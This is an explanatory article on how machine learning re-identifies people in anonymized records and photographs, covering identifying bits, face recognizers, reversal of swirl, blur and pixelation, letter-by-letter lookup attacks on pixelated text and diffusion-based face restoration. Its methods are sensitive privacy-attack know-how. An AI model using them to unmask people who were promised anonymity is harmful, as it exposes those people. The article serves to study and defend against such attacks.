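# Machine learning re-identification of anonymized images and records

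## What it means to anonymize a picture or a record

Anonymizing data means changing it so that nobody can identify the people in it by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Hospitals anonymize patient records before giving them to researchers, and newspapers anonymize photographs of people whom publicity could endanger. In practice, this often means hiding only obvious identifiers, such as names, faces and patient numbers. Machine learning has weakened this protection because software can compare the remaining data with very large collections of other images and records and find those that match.

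A hospital might give researchers the record of one stay, with the patient's name deleted but the date of birth, sex, postcode and diagnosis left in. A news site might publish a photograph of a protest march with a woman at the front carrying a banner. An editor has pixelated her face, so that each square block of pixels shows only its average colour.

Whether either release is anonymous depends on what counts as identifying someone, which doesn't require knowing their name. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation text from the European Data Protection Board, define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. In the guidelines' example, many people on a street shown on live CCTV wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, so "the person in a black suit who is also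 walking a dog" identifies that person. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification need not be zero, only insignificant in reality.

Pseudonymization replaces identifiers with substitutes that someone holding a key or further data can trace back. The hospital does this if it swaps the patient's name for a code and keeps the list that connects codes to names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in a passage that Korff (2025) reproduces in a draft handbook for data protection officers, requires the holder to keep that additional information separately and to protect it. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, says that an organisation that retains the means of identification still holds personal data. The same record may be anonymous in the hands of a research institute that works independently of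 the hospital and has no way to reach the list. For the photograph, the closest equivalent to a key is the original file on the editor's disk.

Re-identification means attaching an identity to a person in data that someone released as anonymous. Computer vision researchers use "person re-identification", or re-ID, for a different task, which would be more clearly called person matching. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding the same person again in images from other cameras. Given the marcher's figure, a re-ID system would return other pictures that probably show her, perhaps at a bus stop an hour earlier, without needing to name her.

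People disagree about how much the difference matters. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), a polemic from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), contrasts "Hey, I've seen you before!" with "Hey, that's Bob!" and accuses privacy advocates of conflating the two. The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than ITIF suggests. An advertiser can make good use of a profile with no name on it, as the science writer Brian Hayes pointed out in *American Scientist* (Hayes (2014)). Matching also makes naming easier. The EDPB counts as one "record" everything in a dataset known to relate to the same individual, images included, and notes that a larger record is more likely to be unique. Each extra picture of the marcher adds to her record, and if a friend has posted just one of them with her name, matching the pictures re-identifies her.

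### Degrading, removing, replacing

*Sanitization of Visual Multimedia Content* (Abbas and Di Pietro, 2022), a survey of image and video protections, sorts the basic ways publishers can hide something into distortion, removal and replacement.

Anonymization can degrade, remove or replace identifying data. Degrading keeps a distorted version of the data. Pixelation does this to a face, as does Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A hospital degrades a record when it replaces a birth date with an age band. Removing deletes the data, for example by dropping the postcode from a record or by opaque redaction of a photograph, which overwrites the face with a uniform colour so that none of its original values remain in the file. Replacing substitutes synthetic data, such as a computer-generated face or a made-up date of birth.

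In their survey, Abbas and Di Pietro rated blur and pixelation as weak protection against both human viewers and machines. They rated black boxes and synthetic faces as strong against both, though a black box ruins much of the picture's usefulness and a synthetic face largely preserves it. These ratings apply to the altered part of the image, and Abbas and Di Pietro warn that body silhouette, clothing style and skin colour can be strong clues to identity once the face is gone. Some of these cues remain because the publisher wants a usable picture, and others because the detection software missed them. Records have the same weakness. The ICO does not accept masking, the deletion of certain values, as an anonymization technique on its own.

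### Identity counted in bits

The cues that survive anonymization can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half supplies one bit of information. Thirty-three such questions can separate 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, people, slightly more than the roughly 8 billion now alive. Few real facts split the world evenly, so a primer by the digital rights group EFF gives the general formula: a fact that is true of a share *p* of people supplies −log₂ *p* bits. A birthday without the year (*p* = 1/365) supplies about 8.5 bits. Living in an American postcode with 452 inhabitants supplied 23.8 bits in 2007, when the world population was 6.6 billion.

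The hospital record contains almost exactly the combination that Hayes worked through for the United States. He assumed 300 million people, half of them male, spread evenly over 30,000 postcodes and 36,500 possible dates of birth. In bits, his assumptions come to this:

| Fact in the record | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| Postcode | 30,000 | 14.9 |
| Full date of birth | 36,500 | 15.2 |
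| Year of birth only | 100 | 6.6 |

Picking one person out of 300 million takes 28.2 bits of information. Sex, postcode and full date of birth together provide 31 bits, so most people should have a unique combination. Hayes calculated that 4,360 of the 5,000 men in a postcode, or 87%, would be unique. Real populations cluster by age and place, which makes fewer people unique. Philippe Golle, whom Hayes cites, estimated from census data that the share is a little over 60%.

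The table also shows the effect of degrading. If the hospital publishes only the year of birth, the three facts supply 22.5 bits and about fifty men share each combination. But the record still includes the diagnosis, and a condition that one person in a thousand has supplies ten bits. That is more than enough to pick one man out of fifty, provided the attacker can find out who has the condition.

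The best argument against bit-counting is that a fact about someone doesn't help identify them unless another database ties it to a name. ITIF gives the example of a favourite colour. Hayes reports a related criticism from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, that nobody can prove a combination of facts is unique without a register of the whole population, and that such registers seldom exist. Voter rolls, for example, leave out everyone who did not register. A match is therefore only probable. Hayes accepts this but replies that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. A shaky match should not convict anyone, but for a patient who was promised confidentiality, even a tentative identification is a breach.

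Bits from different facts do not simply add up, because the facts can overlap. EFF's example is the star sign, which gives 3.6 bits on its own but none to someone who already knows the birthday. A union badge on the marcher's coat adds little if she is carrying the union's banner. An attacker who already knows more also needs fewer bits in total. Someone who has a list of the 2,000 people on the march needs only 11 bits to find her in it.

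### How a recognizer makes a match

Nobody has to add up the cues in a photograph by hand. A recognizer is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that images of the same person lie close together. The face recognizers that Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, tested each take a face image of 112 by 112 pixels and return 512 numbers. The attacker runs the same network over a gallery, which is a collection of images with known identities, and stores the results. Then comes the unknown image, the query. Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of ReID*, write the search as

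*g\** = argmin *d*(**f**(*q*), **f**(*g*)),

where **f** is the network, *q* the query, *g* each gallery image in turn and *d* a measure of distance. The best match *g\** is the gallery image whose embedding lies nearest to the query's, and the system ranks the rest behind it. With a network trained on whole bodies, the same procedure works on the marcher's figure when her face is no use.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked candidate is the right person (*A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*, 2025). It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) reported 57% accuracy both for pixelated faces of 530 celebrities and for blurred faces of 40 people. Guessing would be right 0.19% of the time for the celebrities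 and 2.5% of the time for the smaller group, so the results were about 300 times and 23 times better than chance. With five guesses allowed, accuracy on the celebrity faces rose to 72%.

Even the harder of those tests was a long way from the open street. To pick one face from 530 takes about 9 bits. The other 24 came free, because McPherson and colleagues assumed an attacker who already holds the set of people who might appear in the picture. This is a closed-world test, one in which the target is certain to be in the gallery. In an open-world test the target may be absent. (Ye and colleagues use "open-world" more broadly, to take in raw video, scarce labels and mixed kinds of image as well, but the missing target is the part that matters for privacy.)

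If the marcher is not in the gallery, the recognizer still ranks a stranger first. The usual remedy is a threshold, a minimum similarity below which the system reports no match. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, while raising it makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery. If 1% of searches for people outside the gallery return a false match, searching for a thousand such marchers would still produce about ten wrong names.

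The two kinds of test therefore need different scores. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026), a paper on recognizing people who have changed clothes, reports both. It gives rank-1 accuracy over the full gallery, then the results of ten runs in which a random 80% of the gallery's identities count as present and the other 20% as absent. The score for those runs is the share of present people the system misses when its false-alarm rate is 1%.

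A correct first guess can be useless to an attacker who can't tell that it is correct. NIST (2019), the American standards institute, which tests commercial face recognizers, found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came up first, but with a score so weak that true and false matches looked alike and a human had to decide. The best systems still do very well in NIST's one-to-many test. The trade outlet ID Tech Wire reports that SenseTime's algorithm missed 0.10% of people and NEC's 0.15%, at one false alarm per thousand searches.

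An attacker can judge a match by its score and also by where the top-ranked person's other gallery photos rank. Bhatta and colleagues found that these photos tend to rank high when the match is real and are scattered through the ranking when it is a chance resemblance. In one of their experiments with mugshot-quality queries, a second photo of the same person in second place meant a roughly 85% probability that the match was real. That figure assumes even odds that the person is in the gallery, because they ran every query once with its owner in the gallery and once without. The odds may be much worse for a stranger's photo from a march.

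### Who is looking

The marcher's sister can recognize the coat without a gallery of reference images. People who know the target already have a lot of identifying information. The ICO gives the examples of a relative who works out that a marker on a crime map concerns someone in the family, and an employee who recognizes a colleague's long illness in an absence statistic. With records, the most valuable thing such people know may be that the patient is in the dataset. They often lack access to the data, but they can see the photograph if it is on a news site.

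A curious stranger starts with less than a specialist. The ICO asks publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder", someone reasonably competent who uses the internet, libraries and public documents and is willing to ask around. It now lists AI chatbots among the obvious sources. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification further. This is only a forecast, but if it is right, strangers will gain many of the capabilities that only specialists used to have.

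Companies and states with large galleries can also be attackers. McPherson and colleagues considered the operator of a service that stores photos from a social network, who may already know most users' faces. Their attacker is adaptive: it knows how the publisher hid the faces and trains a network on images hidden in the same way. The EDPB adds police and intelligence agencies, which have legal powers and substantial computing capacity. These groups can also work together. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner cannot run a re-identification technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the EDPB treats the technique as available to the partner.

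### A covered face with a caption

Suppose the news site prints a portrait with a solid black box over the face and the caption "the mayor", followed by the name of the town. The box removes every original pixel of the face, so a face recognizer could do no better than chance. The photograph is still not anonymous, because the caption fits only one living person, so it supplies all 33 bits by itself. Anyone can then find the mayor's name on the town's website.

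Replacing a person's name with a title such as "mayor" does not pseudonymize a record under the GDPR, even though further data is needed to identify the person. The GDPR's definition requires that data to be kept separate and protected, which is impossible for a mayor, whose identity is public.

A vaguer caption makes the case harder to judge. "A councillor", on a council of forty, leaves a little over 5 bits of identifying information to find, and whether anyone will find them depends on who is reading. The EDPB cites *OC v Commission*, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a press release contained personal data. The release was meant for journalists, including investigative reporters with better research skills than the average person, so the court held that the assessment had to consider what those reporters could work out. A reporter who covers the council might recognize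 the councillor's build or wedding ring. If the caption also gives the date of a committee meeting, the reporter can check the minutes to see who attended.

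## Distortions that can be undone or looked up

A solid black box leaves nothing of the original in the picture, but swirls, blur and pixelation leave information that an attacker can exploit in two ways. The attacker can run the distortion backwards to recover the original or something close to it, or apply the same distortion to every plausible original and see which result matches the published picture. People call both methods "reversing" a redaction, which is misleading because the second may work even on a filter that nobody can run backwards.

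### Swirls

A swirl filter rotates pixels around a central point, usually turning the inner ones further than the outer ones. This moves the colours but barely alters them, so an equal swirl in the opposite direction puts them back. The unwarped image is usually accurate enough to recognize a face, although Abbas and Di Pietro note that it is only an approximation, because the software estimates some pixels from their neighbours.

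By 2007, photographs of a man sexually abusing boys had circulated online for years with a swirl over his face, which he or an accomplice had added. Specialists at Germany's federal police worked with Interpol to produce an identifiable picture, according to INTERPOL (2007), but Interpol's network of 186 national bureaus could not identify him. On 8 October, Interpol published the picture and asked the public for help for the first time. *Interpol Working with Broadcast Media, Operations VICO and IDent*, a case study from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that five sources on three continents supplied information, Interpol had the man's name within three days, and Thai police arrested him on 19 October. Police needed people who already knew him to identify him from the restored picture.

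### What averaging destroys

Pixelation mixes colours instead of moving them. For a block of *n* × *n* pixels with values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the average is

*y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ²) / *n*².

McPherson and colleagues describe the effect as a cut in resolution, since the region keeps only one distinct pixel for every *n*² it had.

If a block of four grey pixels has the values 10, 200, 30 and 160, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, averaging them gives 100 for the whole block. A block of 0, 0, 200 and 200 also becomes 100. In all, 8,752,741 combinations of four values average exactly 100, and the published block doesn't show which one was the original. Software that turns such a block back into sharp detail picks a combination that is common in pictures.

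Gaussian blur is harder to classify. It gives the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) the new value

*y*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *G*(*u*, *v*) · *x*(*a* − *u*, *b* − *v*),

where *u* and *v* are horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel. The documentation of the Machine Vision Toolbox gives the weights as

*G*(*u*, *v*) = (1 / 2π*σ*²) · e^(−(*u*² + *v*²) / 2*σ*²).

The standard deviation *σ* sets how far the blur spreads. Software cuts the bell curve off at the edge of a square window, the kernel, which is *K* pixels wide. If a user of the image library OpenCV chooses only *K*, the library works out the rest by a rule that Docs.rs' *Function opencv::imgproc::get_gaussian_kernel* reproduces:

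*σ* = 0.3((*K* − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8.

OpenCV's rule for computing *σ* from the width of a Gaussian kernel gives 3.5 for a kernel 21 pixels wide and 15.2 for one 99 pixels wide. According to a reply in the OpenCV forum thread *Sigma computation in getGaussianKernel*, the kernel then reaches about three standard deviations from the centre, which is precise enough for ordinary 8-bit images. The rule also helps an attacker, who has to guess only the kernel width and not *σ* as well.

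In *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) point out that at full numerical precision no two pictures blur to the same result, so in principle someone can undo a blur much as police undid the swirl. Real software rounds its results, which erases any detail that changes the blurred picture by less than one rounding step. To find out how much detail survives, the researchers wrote a program that starts from random noise, blurs it exactly as the publisher's software would, and adjusts the noise until its blurred version matches the published picture.

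On lightly blurred licence plates, an automatic plate reader got 35% of the characters right before the attack and 88% after it. With a slightly heavier blur, accuracy rose from 26% to 60%. On plates pixelated to a grid of 4 × 4 blocks, it stayed at 24.6%, barely above the 22% that the reader scored when the whole plate was a single flat colour. The program cannot undo pixelation because pixelating a pixelated picture again changes nothing, so the published picture is already a perfect solution, as are countless others.

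Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their blur results come from a worst case. The attacker knew the exact software, its settings and the outline of the blurred area, and both blurs were light, with radii of 1/50 and 1/40 of the plate's diagonal. But some publishers of image collections release their blurring code.

### Looking the answer up

An attacker who knows what kind of content the blocks hide has far fewer pictures to consider. If the four pixels that averaged 100 belong to one of ten digits in a known font, only ten combinations are possible instead of 8.75 million. The attacker draws all ten digits, pixelates each one and keeps the digit whose block averages 100. A real digit usually covers several blocks, which makes it easier to identify because all of them have to match. This is called a lookup attack or dictionary attack. It requires only about 3.3 bits of information,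 enough to choose among ten candidates without restoring the picture.

Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, trace the method to a 2007 blog post by Venkatraman, who applied it to account numbers on American cheques.

Pixelation handles each block separately, so an attacker can recover a long string one character at a time. A computer can work through all ten million values of a seven-digit account number, but it can't pixelate every possible 20-character email address. If each character is one of 64 letters, digits and punctuation marks, there are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible addresses. However, the blocks over the first letter stay the same whatever comes at the end of the address, so the attacker can settle the first letter, then the second, and so on, which takes 20 × 64 = 1,280 comparisons. *Never,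 Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text*, a 2022 post from the security company Bishop Fox, describes this weakness as a lack of diffusion, a term from cryptography. In a good password hash, which has diffusion, changing one character changes the whole output, so a guess that is nearly right looks as wrong as any other.

In practice, the search takes more than 1,280 comparisons, because letters do not line up with blocks and a block that straddles two letters depends on both. Hill and colleagues therefore matched a window of several characters at a time, fixed the leftmost part and moved on by one block. With three characters to a window, the email address would take about five million comparisons (20 × 64³). Each extra character in the address would add 262,144 comparisons, whereas in a search of whole strings it would multiply the number of comparisons by 64.

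### The test on document text

Hill and colleagues found simple matching too brittle for real images, so they replaced it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model used in speech recognition to infer a sequence of sounds from a recording. Here it infers the text from the row of blocks. An attacker can render and pixelate any amount of known text to train the model, which learns how often one group of letters follows another and how often each group produces each pattern of blocks. A standard algorithm then finds the most probable text for the entire row.

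The test used account numbers, email addresses and English sentences, with 20,000 examples of each, split into 10,000 to train the model, 5,000 to tune it and 5,000 to test it. The score is 100% minus the number of single-character corrections needed, as a share of the text's length. At 70%, a sentence about wearing life preservers on the water comes out as "Nokedy is praching water safey anct waring pracarvers", which a patient reader can still work out.

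With blocks as wide as the font size, the model scored between 91% and 96% on the sentences, across four fonts and seven sizes. Simple exact matching did just as well on clean images of account numbers and email addresses. It failed after JPEG compression, which slightly alters the colour of each block, but the model still recovered readable text at the lowest JPEG quality.

The model had a further advantage with sentences. If one block covers exactly two letters, "qu" and "uq" produce the same average, so simple matching cannot distinguish them, but the model can because it has learned that "qu" is common in English. The model could read sentences in 18-point type through 24-pixel blocks, where simple matching failed.

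The same method worked on blurred text. Hill and colleagues first pixelated the blurred image, which evens out small errors in the estimated blur radius, and then ran the model. On 24-point type, it kept a score of 70% up to a blur radius of 45 pixels. Simple matching did so only up to 15 pixels, where a person can nearly read the text unaided.

All of these scores depend on the attacker knowing the font, the type size and the exact position of the block grid. Scores fell quickly with each pixel of error in the position, and finding the position was often the slowest part of the work. The training and test sentences also came from the same collection of plain descriptions, which probably raised the scores. But Hill and colleagues report that they recovered the text from every real screenshot they examined. They withheld those examples on ethical grounds, so readers cannot check this result.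 They did publish one realistic trial, in which a third party pixelated an email address in a screenshot. The model recovered the address exactly, while simple matching returned gibberish.

### Public demonstrations

The tools that later brought the attack to a wider public used simpler matching. *Depix*, a free program, compares each pixelated block with blocks made from a reference screenshot of characters in the same font. Where a block matches in only one place, the program treats the match as correct and uses its position to work out the neighbouring blocks. According to its developer, the attacker has to know the font, and the program fails if the image has been compressed further or if the letters sit at fractions of a pixel, as they sometimes do in modern software.

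Herbert tested Depix for the security company Jumpsec in 2021 and described the results in *Can Depix deobfuscate your data?*. Depix made the developer's example legible in 60 to 90 seconds. It ran for about 45 minutes on a line that Herbert had typed and pixelated but recovered nothing, and it also failed on "Hello World". Herbert concluded that Depix posed minimal risk and published a pixelated image for readers to crack.

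Dan Petro of Bishop Fox recovered the pixelated text in February 2022 with a program called Unredacter. It guesses a letter, pixelates the guess, scores the match and moves to the next letter, backing up when a series of guesses stops fitting. Petro did not know where the block grid lay over the text, but blocks of 5 × 5 pixels allow only 25 positions, and even 8 × 8 blocks allow only 64. A few readable words above the redaction revealed the font. After some hours of manual adjustment, the program needed a few minutes, and Herbert confirmed the answer. Herbert had judged Depix fairly but overestimated how well pixelation protects text.

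Bishop Fox then set a public challenge with blurred text. According to an account that Bishop Fox republished, a consultant at the security firm Optiv won it with an answer that the organizers accepted as close enough. The consultant sharpened the image, which made part of the text legible, then guessed the remaining words, blurred the guesses and compared them with the challenge image. To find the last candidates, the consultant read about the industry of a company that seemed to be named earlier in the text. Movement can also help. In 2025, three viewers read a pixelated part of a video within a day (Geerling, 2025, *It's easier than ever to de-censor videos*).

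### Digits, thumbnails and licence plates

A lookup attack works well on printed text because a computer draws each letter the same way every time. Handwriting varies too much for an attacker to list every version of a digit, so Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on correctly labeled distorted digits. They tested it on handwritten digits and on house numbers from street photographs. For comparison, they also ran their deblurring program on the handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly.

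| Protection | Handwritten, after undoing | Handwritten, classifier | House numbers, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 79.8 | 97.6 | 84.0 |
| Heavier blur | 58.8 | 95.8 | 72.0 |
| 4 × 4 blocks per digit | 23.4 | 83.5 | 55.1 |
| 2 × 2 blocks per digit | 14.7 | 51.2 | 23.8 |
| One block per digit | 5.6 | 22.1 | 19.6 |

The row for 4 × 4 blocks shows the difference between the two meanings of "reversible". Trying to undo the pixelation made the handwritten digits no more readable than before (23.5%), but the classifier still identified five out of six. It identified fewer house numbers, probably because their lettering and backgrounds vary more. Adding random noise to the 4 × 4 blocks lowered the classifier's score on handwritten digits only to 80.9%, though the amount of noise was small.

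Shrinking a page to a thumbnail also merges neighbouring pixels, and Windows can keep small previews of Word documents after someone has deleted the documents. In *Forensic Text Recovery from Document Thumbnails Using Text-Aware U-Net*, Dhabuwala and Xu (2026) trained a neural network on 700 synthetic thumbnails and the matching full-size pages, then ran ordinary text-recognition software on the restored pages. They report recovering more than 81% of characters. That figure may describe a single page, because their overall results exactly match those of the one example they work through. All 1,000 pages used the same font. On a font the network had not seen, the similarity score between restored and true pages fell from 0.991 to 0.779, where 1 means identical. They don't report how many characters they recovered in that case.

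Real surveillance images provide stronger evidence. In the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026), the winning team reached a recognition rate of 82.13%, and three other teams passed 80%. The organizers supplied 20,000 training sets, each with five poor images and five good ones of the same plate, which is the kind of data an adaptive attacker would want. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models that read images still have trouble with distant, blurry text, and that its own specially trained model only matched the strongest of them.

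### What stops a lookup

A lookup fails when too many candidates produce the same output. Hill and colleagues found that accuracy on account numbers fell as the blocks approached the size of the type and began to cover several digits at once. If a single grey block covers a whole seven-digit number, it can take at most 256 values, so on average about 39,000 numbers share each value, and no software can tell them apart.

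The same block may not hide a name. Identifying the councillor on the council of forty takes only a little over 5 bits of information, and a block with 256 possible values can carry up to 8. If the forty surnames differ enough in length and amount of ink, one grey value could identify the right one. Whether a block is coarse enough therefore depends on what else the attacker knows, which the publisher seldom knows. Ordinary prose is also easier to recover than random digits, because the rules of the language eliminate most of the candidates that fit the blocks.

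Hill and colleagues recommend covering text with a solid bar or, better, replacing the words with a placeholder before making the image, which also hides their length. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) found in *Story Beyond the Eye* that even when the text under a bar has been deleted from a PDF, the positions of the remaining characters can leak information about it.

A large set of candidates also protects an image, because an attacker cannot try them all. Letter-by-letter search removes most of that protection from text. Faces keep more of it, because nobody can render every face at every angle and in every light, and a pixelated portrait of the right person will seldom match the published blocks exactly. To recognize a blurred face, an attacker needs a neural network that has learned to ignore differences in angle and lighting.

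## Recognizing a blurred face and restoring one

Recognition means identifying the person in a blurred photograph, and restoration means producing a clear picture of their face. An attacker can do either without the other. For example, software may be able to name a woman in a blurred photograph of a protest march without anyone seeing her features, or it may produce a sharp portrait that matches none of the labeled photos it searches. A colleague could still recognize her from the portrait, but it could also show a face that isn't hers.

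Recognizing a blurred face is easier than restoring it because the software only has to choose among known faces. Suppose an editor pixelates a grey portrait of 224 × 224 pixels into blocks of 16 × 16. The face is now a grid of 196 blocks, each with one of 256 shades, so it can carry at most 196 × 8 = 1,568 bits of information, compared with 401,408 for the original. That is far too little to restore the face, but picking one person out of 530 takes only about 9 bits. Most of the 1,568 bits don't help identify the person, since neighbouring blocks have similar shades and the same face produces different blocks in different light, but a small fraction of them is enough.

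Restoration has to supply the missing 99.6%. Some of this detail can be recovered from the degraded picture. For example, a dark band of blocks above the eye limits where the eyebrow can be. A generative model invents the rest, adding plausible detail that the degraded picture doesn't support. Recovered and invented detail look equally sharp in the finished portrait.

### Training on hidden faces

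In 2016, McPherson and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks could identify obscured faces that people could not. Their adaptive attacker collects clear, named photographs, including other photographs of the target, applies the publisher's filter to them, and trains a network to identify the people in the filtered copies. The attacker doesn't need to know which features survive the filter, because the network learns patterns that distinguish one person from another.

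For the larger of their two face tests, they collected 66,033 photographs of 530 celebrities from online articles, set aside ten of each person for testing and trained the network on the rest. It identified 75.5% of the clear test pictures correctly. Pixelating the pictures in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels lowered accuracy to 65.3%, and blocks of 16 × 16 lowered it to 57.6%. Even the coarsest pixelation reduced accuracy by only 18 percentage points, and more than half of the errors at that level would have occurred without pixelation. A stronger network would probably have done better on both clear and pixelated pictures.

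Two features of that test made the attack easier than it would be against the marcher. The network had about 115 training photographs of each celebrity, and few private people have that many named pictures online. The faces also filled the whole image, so 16-pixel blocks still left 14 blocks across each face. On a face 50 pixels wide, a likely size in a photograph of a crowd, the same filter would leave about three. A publisher therefore can't tell much from the block size without also knowing how large the face is.

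McPherson and colleagues tested blurring with the tool that YouTube offered to people uploading sensitive footage, without knowing how it worked. They put portraits of 40 people into videos, uploaded them, had YouTube blur the faces, and downloaded the results as training data for a neural network. The network identified 57.75% of the blurred faces correctly, compared with 95% of the clear ones. The right person was among its top five guesses 85.75% of the time. The researchers tried to recognize the blurred faces themselves and could not. The test was small, with 400 blurred frames made from only 80 photographs.

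They also attacked P3, a photo-sharing system that encrypts the most significant part of a JPEG file and leaves the rest public. P3's designers had concluded that the system protected privacy because standard face detection and recognition software failed on the public part. A network trained on P3's output identified 40% of the 530 celebrities at one of the settings the designers recommended, and 17.4% at the strictest setting.

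### Tests that overstate privacy

P3's designers had tested their system only with naive recognition, a term Newton, Sweeney and Malin used in 2005. A naive recognizer is trained only on clear faces, while a parrot recognizer is trained on faces obscured in the same way as the target's, as an adaptive attacker's would be. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that much of the research on anonymizing faces still relied on naive tests. They show how misleading these tests can be with an imagined filter that cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them into the same new order each time. A naive recognizer would fail, so the filter would appear to work very well, although anyone could put the blocks back.

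Hanisch and colleagues tested ten ways of hiding a face on 1,000 celebrities, using eight to 20 photographs of each. They gave several recognizers three quarters of each person's photographs, with the faces hidden, as references and tested whether they could identify the people in the rest. Guessing would have scored 0.1%. On nine of the ten methods, almost every recognizer scored below 30%. The exception was ArcFace, which they had retrained on photographs of 9,000 other people with faces hidden in the same way. It scored above 60% on faces under a Gaussian blur with a kernel 101 pixels wide, in pictures only 224 pixels wide.

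All of these recognizers had anonymized photographs of the people they were trying to name, so those photographs alone do not explain ArcFace's success. It had also learned from thousands of strangers which facial features stay the same under blur. This makes the attack more practical than the 2016 version, because an attacker who wants to name the marcher needs only a handful of photographs of her, rather than a hundred, and a large collection of other people's faces to blur. For most anonymization methods, mixed sets of strangers' photographs, some with only a quarter anonymized, often worked as well as fully anonymized ones.

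Testing an anonymization method with only the best available recognizer can underestimate the risk of re-identification. Eigenfaces, an older technique that describes each face as a mixture of a few standard patterns, performed worst on clear photographs but better than most of the modern recognizers on blurred ones. Hanisch and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several recognizers of different designs.

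The researchers also object to testing on large crowds. A large gallery makes recognition harder because it is likely to include a lookalike of the target, so it is an easy test for an anonymization method. Real attackers often know something that shortens the list, such as the names of the 2,000 people on the march. Accuracy rose faster than chance as the researchers reduced the number of people. When they also selected the people who were easiest to tell apart, accuracy on blurred faces started near 80% instead of near 60%. That selection measures the risk to people with distinctive faces rather than to an average person, but it is a reasonable test for a publisher who has promised anonymity to everyone in a picture.

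### Undoing the filter before recognition

Because most recognizers are designed for clear faces, another attack is to restore the face first and then give it to an ordinary recognizer. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024), in *Fantômas*, tried this on 15 anonymization methods. Their attacker treats the filter as a black box. On a social media site that automatically hides bystanders' faces, for example, the attacker uploads clear photographs and gets back copies with the faces hidden. A neural network then learns from these pairs to turn a hidden face into a clear one. Todt and colleagues trained it on 4,500 people and tested it on 300 others, so its training data included no photographs of its targets.

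A neural network can restore an anonymized face by inversion or reconstruction. Inversion undoes the filter's operation, for instance by returning shuffled blocks to their places, and it can be exact. Reconstruction uses what faces have in common to fill in what is missing. For example, if one eye is brown, the other almost certainly is too. A reconstructed face always differs somewhat from the original, and it can contain invented details.

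Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible. After restoration, faces scrambled by a fixed shuffle were almost as recognizable as the originals. Blur and pixelation were partly reversed, although the blur was fairly light, with a kernel of 29 pixels. For the other four methods, recognition never exceeded 15%, though guessing among 300 people would score only 0.3%. Two of these methods replace the face with a synthetic one, and two average it with nine similar faces from a separate collection.

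A formal privacy guarantee does not always prevent a face from being restored. A method called DP Snow turns a random share of the pixels grey, half of them in this test, and has a proof of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what someone releases. The network still restored these faces almost perfectly, since a missing pixel is usually close in colour to its neighbours. The proof is correct, but it compares two pictures that differ in a single pixel, so it protects individual pixels rather than the person pictured.

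An attacker needs to train the network on images altered with the same filter as the target images, but the training faces can come from a different source. For most anonymization methods, a network trained on computer-generated faces still worked on photographs of real celebrities. A network trained on one blur width did worse on another, and the drop in performance grew with the difference in width.

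Restoring a face did not always improve recognition. When a black bar covered the eyes, a recognizer trained on faces with the same bar did better than one that received restored faces. Todt and colleagues took this as a sign that a missing feature harms recognition less than a wrong one. A recognizer trained without the eyes can rely on the mouth and jaw, while one given a restored face will also compare the realistic but invented eyes.

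McPherson and colleagues had argued that people may no longer be the right judges of whether a face is hidden. Todt and colleagues tested this by showing 98 volunteers pairs of photographs, one of them anonymized, and asking whether both showed the same person. Face recognition software working from restored versions generally did better than the volunteers, but for most methods the gap was small. Part of the gap may exist because the volunteers could answer "not sure" and the software could not. Software has a much greater advantage when searching a gallery of thousands, which no volunteer could do.

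### Fifty attempts and a vote

*Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Revelio, a system that restores a blurred face and then searches for a match in a large gallery of named photographs. The attacker also uses the gallery to train the restoration model. In the main experiment, the gallery held 28,000 photographs of 6,084 celebrities.

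The restoration model is a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a clear photograph *c* and mixes it with random noise *ε*, more of it at each step *t*:

*c*ₜ = √γₜ · *c* + √(1 − γₜ) · *ε*.

The number γₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the face gradually disappears. A neural network *N* receives the noisy picture and the noise level and has to predict the noise. In Revelio it also receives *b*, the blurred version of the same photograph. Training makes the error

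‖*N*(*b*, *c*ₜ, γₜ) − *ε*‖²

as small as possible over all the photographs in the collection.

To restore a published picture *b*, the software starts from pure noise and works backwards, removing some of the predicted noise at each step:

*c*ₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (*c*ₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − γₜ) · *N*(*b*, *c*ₜ, γₜ)) + √(1 − αₜ) · *ε*ₜ,

where αₜ = γₜ/γₜ₋₁ and *ε*ₜ is a little fresh noise. Without *b*, this procedure would produce a realistic face of no one in particular. With it, each step moves towards a face that fits the blurred picture.

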